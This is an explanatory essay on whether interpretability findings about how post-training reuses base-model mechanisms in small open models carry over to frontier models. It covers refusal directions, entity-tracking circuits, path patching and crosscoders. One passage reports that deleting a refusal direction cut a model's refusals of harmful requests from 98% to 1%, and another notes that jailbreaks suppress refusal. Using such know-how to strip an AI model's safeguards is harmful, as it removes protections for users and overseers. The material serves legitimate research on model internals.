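# Extrapolating findings about fine-tuning mechanisms from small open-weight models to frontier systems

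## Why small models are used to reason about frontier models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, it learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training is *post-training*, which turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

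Post-training takes several forms. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. This is called *distillation* when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a reward scores the model's own outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. People often use "fine-tuning" loosely for any of these. For example, anyone can download three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts): the base model, the Instruct version that Meta took through its full post-training, and a version that a separate project, Tülu 3, made by running only SFT on the same base.

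Studies of small models often conclude that post-training mostly uses what the model already learned in pretraining. If that is right, a tool built on the base model should still work on the assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of base Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the Instruct version. Across six datasets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the Instruct version.

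People most want to understand *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, but few outside the companies that build them can examine their internals. So outsiders study an open model as a *surrogate* and use what they find to draw conclusions about the closed one.

### Looking inside a model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets beginners experiment on models. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an *activation*.

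A *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, described precisely enough to be tested by intervening on the computation. A *circuit* is the set of model components and connections that together carry out a mechanism. A *feature* is a direction in the activations that represents a recognisable concept or function. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and moving that point in one direction might mean "more about Texas".

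Researchers look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small extra network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues used SAEs on two open chat models to find features behind refusals, then altered those features to see whether the replies changed.

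*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a small circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the researchers found a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin in the circuit. When they suppressed that group and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using Texas as an intermediate step, although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

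*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts that differ in one fact:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it has, that place carries information about which landmark is in question.
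4. Repeat for every other place of interest.

When one prompt produces the behaviour and the other does not, copying an activation from the working run into the failing one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but damaging A alone removes it. If either component is enough, damaging A alone may have little effect, because B still produces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching finds only what handles the *difference* between the two prompts. Patching between the Louvre and Colosseum prompts will miss any component that registers "this sentence is about a location", since both prompts share that property.

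*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations in order to change behaviour. To get a direction for refusal, Du and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position. Adding r to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 100%. Deleting the component of the activations along r lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%. A reply counts as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I can't", so the score doesn't measure how useful the other replies are.

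### Reused, modified or new

For example, an assistant declines to explain how to make explosives, whereas its base model might have continued the text. Post-training could have produced this difference in three ways.

In *mechanism reuse*, the fine-tuned behaviour runs on mechanisms already present in the base model. With refusal, the base model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones and produce a refusal, and post-training only made it more reliable at refusing the requests it recognised as harmful. A *modified* mechanism has a recognisable forerunner in the base model, but post-training has changed it so much that the original version would not produce the fine-tuned behaviour. A *new* mechanism has no forerunner in the base model.

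These accounts imply different results for *model diffing*, the comparison of a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. If post-training reused an existing mechanism, a refusal direction computed from the base model should also control refusal in the assistant. If post-training modified the mechanism, that direction should work poorly or only for some purposes. If the mechanism is new, the base model should contain no refusal direction worth transferring.

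Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, favoured the view that the direction already exists in base models and safety training repurposes it. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes it. They found that the base direction raised the Instruct model's refusals of harmless requests to only 8%, against 100% for the Instruct model's own direction. In the SFT version, the base direction raised these refusals to 85%, but deleting it did nothing to stop refusals of harmful requests. The base direction reached only 59% even in the base model it came from, so some of the failure to transfer may come from a weak estimate of the direction rather than a change in the underlying mechanism.

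Refusal also has several parts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing; some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with a shared core of SAE features and other features specific to each category. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that a model learns many separate concepts of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. If so, refusal would be only partly reused from pretraining, because fine-tuning would add the connections.

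A model labeled "base" may already have been trained on assistant-style text. A reader commenting on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, pointed out that the pretraining data for Alibaba's Qwen2 models included instruction data and text written by an earlier Qwen model. Finding a refusal mechanism in such a base model shows that the mechanism existed before post-training, but not whether ordinary web text would have produced it.

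### What an outsider can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to AI systems into levels. With *black-box* access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. With *white-box* access, a person can see the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. *Outside-the-box* access provides information about how the developer made the system, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Patching and steering need white-box access, or an arrangement that lets outsiders run any experiment on the model without being able to copy it.

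An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, so everyone has white-box access to it. If the developer also published the base model, an outsider can do everything described above. But the training data usually stays hidden, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes about white-box access in general, so it is hard to check what a "base" model learned from.

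Outsiders use a closed model through an API, a service that takes prompts and returns replies. They can measure the model's behaviour in great detail, but commercial APIs do not expose activations, so they can test mechanisms only indirectly. If the developer has never released the base version in any form, they also cannot measure how the model behaved before post-training. When the finished model refuses a request, they cannot tell whether the base model would have refused one time in five, as base Llama-3.1-8B did in Du and colleagues' test, or never.

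### Why the research stays below seventy billion parameters

The most obvious reason to use small models is that they need less memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one research-grade GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it needs two 80-gigabyte GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes models of that size as feasible for well-equipped laboratories and anything larger as much harder to work with. A 530-billion-parameter model, for example, needs about a terabyte of memory spread over several machines just to load. Holding both a base model and its fine-tuned version in memory doubles each of these figures.

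The experiments further multiply the compute required. A full patching sweep needs one run for every combination of layer and token, so a 20-token prompt in a model with 80 layers takes 1,600 runs for a single pair of prompts. Researchers also have to train new SAEs for each model unless someone has already published a set. Code written for one processor needs reworking when the model is split across many. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built their system to ease this problem by hosting very large open models centrally and letting researchers send experiments to them.

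Model diffing also requires matched pairs of models. Some developers publish an assistant without its base model, and versions from the stages in between are even rarer. Du and colleagues worked with pairs between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, the range where such sets are easiest to find and take the least compute to run.

Habit probably also plays a part. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. More capable open models already existed. The survey dates from 2024, and the share may have fallen since, but many of the field's methods come from that period. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) based its recommendations on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Arditi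 and colleagues studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, which is near the top of the usual range.

### The inference

Written out, the reasoning from small models to frontier models goes like this:

1. In small open-weight models, post-training produces a certain behaviour mainly by reusing mechanisms of the base model.
2. Frontier models are similar to those small models in the respects that decide whether post-training reuses mechanisms.
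3. So in frontier models, too, post-training produces that behaviour mainly by reuse.

Premise 1 can be false for a given behaviour, and two careful groups have disagreed about whether it holds for refusal. But anyone with the weights can rerun the experiment. Premise 2 is the one in dispute. Frontier models are larger and their developers train them differently, and outsiders cannot inspect their weights to check whether the premise holds. None of these differences refutes the premise by itself, since a difference in size, for example, matters only if size affects reuse. But nobody has established which differences do matter.

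*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, notes that most of the research concerns just three families of models and calls whether it generalises to others "currently a somewhat open question". The review distinguishes between whether methods transfer and whether conclusions do, since a technique may work on a new model but give a different answer. It focuses mainly on differences in architecture rather than size, but a frontier model may differ from a small surrogate in both.

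Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extrapolating from some language models to others. Unlike pollsters, who can sample from a known population, researchers have no agreed account of what a representative sample of language models would be, so it is unclear which models a finding in a few of them is evidence about. It is also unclear what "the same mechanism" means in two different networks. Trott lists five possible senses: the components might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy corresponding regions of weight space. An extrapolation about refusal is much easier to defend in the first sense than in the last.

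Trott's own experiment gives premise 2 modest support. It tracked attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend to the immediately preceding token. It used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine separately initialised copies of each. In all four sizes these heads emerged after roughly two billion tokens of training, though in larger models they appeared earlier and became stronger. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing. The function and its timing therefore carried over across a nearly thirtyfold range of size. But this function is about as simple as a component's function can be, the largest model was tiny by current standards, and the experiment covered only pretraining.

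The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Trott discusses, also gives a theoretical reason to expect similarity between models. It predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent things in increasingly similar ways, and perhaps also share mechanisms. If so, a finding in one very large model should be a good guide to another. The hypothesis gives less support for extrapolating from small models, because it implies that they have converged least.

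## State exactly what is supposed to carry over

People often shorten the reuse claim to "fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms", a phrase from the title of a 2024 study by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues. The study examined one task in a model with seven billion parameters. The phrase can mean several things, some of which cannot be true of a larger model with a different design, so anyone who applies it to a frontier model needs to know what the researchers measured.

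### Entity tracking in LLaMA-7B

Prakash and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared online, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. FLoat-7B's training adjusted all the weights, while Goat-7B's used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

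The task was to track which object is in which box (entity tracking). Each prompt lists seven objects with their boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. LLaMA-7B got 66%, Vicuna-7B got 67%, and the two models fine-tuned only on arithmetic got 82%.

The researchers found the circuit in LLaMA-7B using *path patching*, a finer version of activation patching that overwrites the signal sent from one component to another. They kept the attention heads whose corrupted signals most lowered the probability of the right answer, then dropped those that added little. This left 72 heads in four groups, which together find the right object's position in the list, pass that position to the end of the prompt, and retrieve the object there. The model therefore relies mainly on the object's position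 in the list, and much less on the letter of its box.

The researchers then replaced the output of every other attention head with its average, so that only the 72 heads could respond to the details of a prompt, and calculated:

faithfulness = accuracy of the circuit alone / accuracy of the full model

The same 72 attention heads had a faithfulness of 1.00 in LLaMA-7B, 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, 0.89 in Goat-7B and 0.88 in FLoat-7B. Random sets of the same size got almost every prompt wrong.

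When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, each containing 54 of the 72 heads in LLaMA-7B's circuit. They concluded that fine-tuning had added components to the circuit. But some of that growth may come from the search, because path patching ranks heads without giving a natural cutoff, and the researchers started with 90 heads in LLaMA-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model. They also ran Goat-7B's 175-head circuit inside the base LLaMA-7B, where it reached 77% accuracy, compared with 66% for the full model. This suggests that some of the "added" heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning, while other heads in the base model were lowering its accuracy.

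The study also introduced *cross-model activation patching*. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. The cross-model version uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads, such as those that fetch the object.
2. Run LLaMA-7B on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones. Let LLaMA-7B compute everything else as usual.
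3. Do this for many prompts and compare the accuracy with LLaMA-7B's normal 66% and Goat-7B's 82%.
4. Repeat for the other groups of heads.

If accuracy rises, that group's output contains something that fine-tuning improved and that the base model can use. Patching in the fetching heads alone brought LLaMA-7B up to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching in the heads that pass the position along gave a smaller but substantial gain. The patching might not have worked at all, since fine-tuning could have changed how the model encodes information so much that LLaMA-7B could no longer use it.

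The result shows where the improvement becomes visible, which may be later than where it arises. The fetching heads sit near the end of the circuit, so their saved outputs include any improvement from earlier steps in Goat-7B. The method also needs two models with matching heads, so it works for a base model and its own fine-tuned versions but can't compare LLaMA-7B with a frontier model.

### Further evidence for reuse

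The previous year, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using models whose abilities they controlled. They built some directly from short computer programs. They trained others, with about three million parameters, on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count the a's in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the b's. Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one, and the evidence indicates that it did. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the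 model's ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's.

They also trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. The fairest comparison is with a control model pretrained on stories without twists. Two of the fine-tuned models started at the same rate as the control, using twists in 12% of stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, those two models used them in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. Fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the ability to write twists without removing it.

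In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, directly on the task they were testing. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the right name, in this case "Rebecca". They measured how far the model's raw score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.55 before fine-tuning and 26.83 after 100 passes through the training data.

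The heads in the original circuit produced nearly all of this increase. Heads that had newly joined the circuit contributed 1.2 of the 6.22 points after one pass and 0.41 of the 26.65 points after 100 passes. The new heads duplicated what other heads already did, and some backup heads, which normally matter only when the main ones fail, started doing the main job. The researchers saw the same strengthening on a second task, in which the model has to produce a number greater than a number given in the prompt.

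They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on wrong answers, which taught it to complete the sentence with "Mark". Most of the changes were within the existing circuit, where heads that had copied "Rebecca" into the answer now copied "Mark". Retraining on correct answers restored their original behavior. A head can therefore stay in a circuit while fine-tuning reverses what it does.

The 2023 and 2024 results made reuse the default expectation, but they came from models far weaker than any current frontier model. The GPT-2 study is more recent, but it used an even older model.

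### Tasks the base model does badly

In all this work on real language models, the base model could already do the task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was why earlier researchers had found reuse. They chose mathematical tasks with more room for improvement: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and evaluating simple functions. Base accuracy ranged from 9.9% to 46.9%, and fine-tuning all the weights raised it to between 63.6% and 100%.

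Most experiments used Pythia-1.4B, with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B for comparison. Wang and colleagues treated each model as a network of *nodes* (attention heads and other components) joined by *edges* (the connections between them). They estimated how much each edge affected the output and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They repeated the search at ten points during fine-tuning and calculated a change rate, which is the average number of nodes or edges that changed from one point to the next, divided by the number in the original circuit.

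The nodes stayed largely the same, but the edges changed two to three times as fast. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had formed new circuits, mainly by reconnecting existing components. They found the same pattern with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that the circuit's edges changed, but weaker evidence that the mechanism did. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges ranks in the top 5%, so the edges can change while the list of nodes stays the same. That alone would make edges look less stable than nodes. Wang and colleagues also did not run the test that Prakash and colleagues relied on, in which the base model's circuit has to do the task alone inside the fine-tuned model. The starting point is also odd, because when a base model gets most answers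 wrong, a faithful circuit reproduces those wrong answers.

Another of their experiments suggests that even a rewired circuit may reuse existing parts. On two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, the base model's accuracy was 0.9%. Yet 470 of the 1,000 most important edges for these problems were also among the top 1,000 in a merger of the circuits for the two separate steps. Those two circuits shared 357 of their top 1,000 edges with each other.

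OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models compared, had the highest change rates for both nodes and edges. This is a reason not to assume that larger models reuse more. But the three models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

### Why the results disagree

The results line up fairly well with how much the base model could already do:

| Study and task | Base score | Fine-tuned score | Trained on the task itself? | Main finding |
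|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues: who received the flowers | about 98% correct | larger margin for the right name | yes | existing heads grew stronger |
| Prakash and colleagues: objects in boxes (Goat-7B) | 66% | 82% | no | same circuit, with added heads |
| Wang and colleagues: addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% | yes | similar nodes, many new edges |
| Wang and colleagues: number sequences | 15.7% | 91.5% | yes | similar nodes, many new edges |

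Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B had 80% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the boxes task. The equivalent figure is 48% for addition and subtraction up to 100, and 17% for number sequences. Strengthening a mechanism the base model already has is probably the easiest way for training to reduce errors if that mechanism mostly works, but it may not help much if the mechanism mostly fails.

Training on the task doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 small kept its original mechanism even after 100 passes of training directly on the name task. The method of finding circuits is harder to rule out as an explanation. The two studies that found reuse in real language models used path patching and focused on attention heads, while Wang and colleagues used a faster approximation and focused on edges. Their finding that the nodes stayed similar agrees with the earlier work. A cleaner comparison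 would apply one method to an easy task and a hard task in the same model, which none of these studies did.

The counting experiments give some independent support, because the researchers deliberately varied what the base model knew. When b-counting was common in pretraining, the models learned to count b's properly even if most of the fine-tuning data allowed the shortcut. When it was very rare, they mostly used the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call an existing ability *strongly relevant* if adapting it solves the whole new task, and *weakly relevant* if it solves only the fine-tuning examples. A model can therefore reuse an existing ability without learning the task. For example, the model that counted a's and added one failed when the shortcut stopped working.

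So the finding needs a scope condition. *When a base model already achieves most of the fine-tuned model's performance on a task, supervised fine-tuning usually improves that performance by strengthening mechanisms the base model already uses for the task.* These studies don't show where "most" begins. Addition and subtraction up to 100 is a borderline case, since the base model was right almost half the time and fine-tuning still changed its wiring a lot. The claim covers only supervised fine-tuning because none of the experiments used reinforcement learning, which may differ from distillation in this respect. Nearly all of the experiments trained on one narrow kind of data, which is a poor stand-in for the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant.

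The condition applies to the base version of the model the finding is being extended to. Pythia-1.4B rarely completes number sequences correctly, but the base version of a frontier model could probably do so easily. A small model might therefore need new wiring for a task that a frontier model handles by reusing existing wiring. Conversely, results from tasks that small base models do well may not carry over to the hardest things a frontier model learns in post-training, because its base version may have done those badly.

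### When two models share a mechanism

The five senses of "same mechanism" that Trott distinguishes help to separate the parts of the claim that can travel to another model. Applied to entity tracking, they would mean:

| Type of match | What it would mean for entity tracking |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that look up an object by its place in the list. |
| Developmental | These heads appear after a similar amount of pretraining. |
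| Positional | They sit at a similar depth, for example halfway through the layers. |
| Relational | In both models, heads that detect the position feed heads that fetch the object. |
| Configurational | The heads occupy corresponding regions of the space of possible weights. |

Trott thinks the functional match is probably the only one that is strictly necessary. The others strengthen the case and show more about how similar the models are. Matching heads by exact position makes little sense because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The same function could be in head 3 of one model and head 7 of another, even if both have the same design and training data.

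In Trott's experiment with heads that attend to the previous token, the heads' development over training matched across models more closely than their location did. A single curve based only on the number of training steps explained 95% of the variation, across all Pythia sizes and random seeds, in how much attention the strongest of these heads gave to the previous token. But in copies of the 14-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed, the heads were in different layers, usually the third or fourth, and their positions agreed even less across sizes.

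If depth varies between copies of a single tiny model, it is unlikely to carry over exactly from a 7-billion-parameter model to a frontier one. The timing result is more encouraging, but Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the functional match, which matters most.

The claim that fine-tuning reuses an existing mechanism is weaker than a claim that any of these features match between models, because it only compares a base model with its own fine-tuned version. A frontier model might track entities in a completely different way from LLaMA-7B, perhaps by the letter on the box, and its fine-tuned version could still reuse its base version's mechanism. The finding about reuse would then carry over even though the circuit did not.

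### One sentence as four claims

"Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms" can stand for at least four claims about the boxes task, each adding something to the one before:

1. The base model has components that find an object's place in the list and fetch the object.
2. In the fine-tuned model, components with this function cause the right answers.
3. The base model's circuit accounts for a stated share of the fine-tuned model's performance.
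4. The fine-tuned model does the work with the same heads, in the same layers, as the base model.

The first claim could hold in a model of any size or design, because it describes what the mechanism does, not where its parts are. But it is less likely to carry over if the description is more specific. A frontier system's base model very likely has some way of looking up objects, but it is less certain that it looks them up by their place in the list, because a larger model could have learned a different method.

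The second claim could also hold anywhere, but showing it requires an intervention. In the counting experiments, a simple classifier could often still read the number of a's from the internal states of models that had stopped giving that number as their answer. Finding a familiar feature inside a fine-tuned frontier model therefore wouldn't show that the feature determines the model's answers. Someone would have to alter the feature and see the answers change.

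The third claim needs a number, and the number depends on what the share is a share of. LLaMA-7B's 72 heads reached 73% accuracy inside Goat-7B, whose full accuracy is 82%. That is 89% of the total. But the base model already scored 66%, so fine-tuning added 16 points and the original circuit captured only 7 of them:

share of the improvement = (73 − 66) / (82 − 66) = 44%

For FLoat-7B the figure is 38%. Reports of "89%" and "44%" describe the same experiment. Cross-model patching recovered the full improvement, but it used heads from Goat-7B's larger circuit, including some outside the original 72. A similar claim could be true of another model, but neither percentage should be expected to carry over, because both depend on how good the base model was and how many heads the researchers chose to include.

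The fourth claim can hold only between a base model and its own descendants. Three quarters of LLaMA-7B's circuit reappeared in the circuits of the two arithmetic models, and a frontier developer could look for the same kind of overlap between its own base and fine-tuned models. The specific heads can't be matched outside the LLaMA-7B family, because a model with more layers and heads has no exact counterpart to, say, head 3 of layer 21. Some designs make "the same place" harder to define even between a base model and its descendant. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each token through only some of the model's parameters, so fine-tuning could leave a component intact but change which tokens reach it. Overlap alone is also weak evidence of reuse, since GPT-2's heads stayed in the circuit while learning to copy the wrong name.

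One could reasonably propose this version of the claim for a frontier model: "On tasks where the base model already had most of the final performance, the fine-tuned model gets its answers from mechanisms the base model already used for those tasks, and these mechanisms account for at least half of the improvement." Half is only an example, but whoever makes the claim should choose the figure before seeing the results. The claim doesn't refer to heads or layers or require the frontier model to solve the task as LLaMA-7B does. If it is false, the developer could show this because they have both sets of weights.

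## Choose a measure of reuse that means the same at every size

An outsider who can't test a frontier model can measure reuse in a *scale series*, a set of open models of different sizes measured in the same way, and look for a trend. This only works if the measure depends on reuse and not on size itself, but each of the three main measures can change with size while reuse stays the same.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it costs |
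|---|---|---|
| Component overlap | parts found in both the base and the fine-tuned circuit, divided by parts found in either | a circuit search in each model, for one task at a time |
| Shared features | features that both models use, divided by all features in a dictionary trained on both | training a large dictionary on activations from both models |
| Gap recovered | improvement from steering the base model, divided by improvement from fine-tuning | finding directions to steer with, then testing the base, steered and fine-tuned models |

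### Component overlap

If B is the set of attention heads in the base model's circuit and F is the set in the fine-tuned model's circuit, then:

overlap = |B ∩ F| / |B ∪ F|

The same formula works for edges. But it treats each head as a fixed unit with a fixed function, and there is good evidence against this.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during pretraining. They used four simple tasks, including the name task that Chhabra and colleagues used with GPT-2. For each task, they kept the smallest set of edges that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

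On the name task, every model from 160 million parameters up used much the same algorithm. Some heads detect that one name has appeared twice, others signal which name to avoid, and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. To test each step, the researchers disabled the heads they expected to matter and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every head that could have influenced the step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. One small difference was that the 160-million-parameter model lacked a type of head that the larger models used.

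The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such functions, and performance held steady. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but these correlations come from only a handful of model sizes. The study covers one model family and no fine-tuning, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

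Suppose, for example, that a task takes three steps and fine-tuning changes none of them. In the small model, only two heads can do each step, so the search finds the same six heads before and after fine-tuning. In the large model, eight heads can do each step, and any four of them are enough to pass the 80% threshold. Fine-tuning slightly changes which heads rank highest, so the second search picks a different set of four for each step. If the choice is effectively random, the two sets will have about two heads in common.

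| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in each circuit | 6 | 12 |
| Heads in both circuits | 6 | 6 |
| Heads in either circuit | 6 | 18 |
| Overlap | 100% | 33% |
| Steps that work as before | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Someone who plotted only the overlap would conclude that reuse collapses in larger models.

Real overlaps are also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different versions of the same task in the same model shared, on average, only 30% to 66% of their top edges. An overlap of 50% between a base model and its fine-tuned version could therefore be no lower than the overlap between two versions of one task. High overlap can mislead too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2 models, one common search method found circuits for different tasks that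 shared 62% to 100% of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons shared at most 19%, except between two closely related tasks.

It is also unclear what "size" means for a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B and Pythia-160M behaved similarly on its measures, perhaps because both have about 10,000 possible edges despite their different parameter counts. It also reports that two circuit measures had a correlation of 0.96 when five models were pooled, but an average correlation of 0.01 within individual models. A trend across a few models can therefore come from differences in their layout that are unrelated to the question.

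Matching heads by role is safer. Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a web page describing a test for circuits, matches heads by role and relative depth, then divides the number of matches by the size of the larger model's circuit. But if each head has only one counterpart, a circuit of 6 heads can match at most half of a circuit of 12, so this score also falls as the larger model's circuit grows. Tigges and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating, for each step, how much of the effect a type of head accounts for, regardless of how many heads there are.

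### Shared features in a crosscoder

A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on two models at once, here a base model and its fine-tuned version. It gives each feature a single activation strength but two directions, one for each model. If training shrinks a feature's base direction to nothing, the feature plays no part in reconstructing the base model's activations and appears to be new. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) expresses this as a ratio of the two directions' lengths:

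R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_fine-tuned‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 means that only the fine-tuned model seems to.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many apparently new features are already in the base model. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The original crosscoder design keeps features sparse by charging each one a penalty, where f is its activation strength:

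penalty = f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This can go wrong in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does. Keeping a short base direction would increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error, so training removes it. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but in the part that the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct.

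In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses different features for each. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A base-only feature and a separate chat-only feature together add 1 + 1 = 2. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns the separate features, the chat-only one looks like something fine-tuning added.

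Minder and colleagues proposed a test for these errors, called *latent scaling*. For each chat-only feature:

1. Find the multiplier that makes the feature fit the crosscoder's error on the base model as closely as possible, and do the same for the chat model.
2. Divide the base multiplier by the chat multiplier. A high ratio is a sign of complete shrinkage.
3. Repeat both steps with the reconstructed activations in place of the errors. Here a high ratio is a sign of latent decoupling.

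A feature counted as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features that the original design labeled chat-only did not meet both thresholds.

They also changed how the crosscoder is trained. Their preferred version, *BatchTopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features, about 100 at a time on average. One shared feature takes up one of these places and two separate features take up two, so training favours the shared one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test. But the method does not separate newly learned features from old ones that have started to activate in new situations, which would be a form of reuse, so even a corrected count of chat-only features may include mechanisms that are not new.

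Model size adds a different problem. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal research note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that features compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one, so shared features take priority when places are scarce. In the researchers' synthetic data, exclusive features behaved normally when 450 true features had 4,096 places. When 700 true features had 1,024 places, each exclusive feature activated more often, apparently because it had to cover several concepts. The researchers think real models are similarly crowded.

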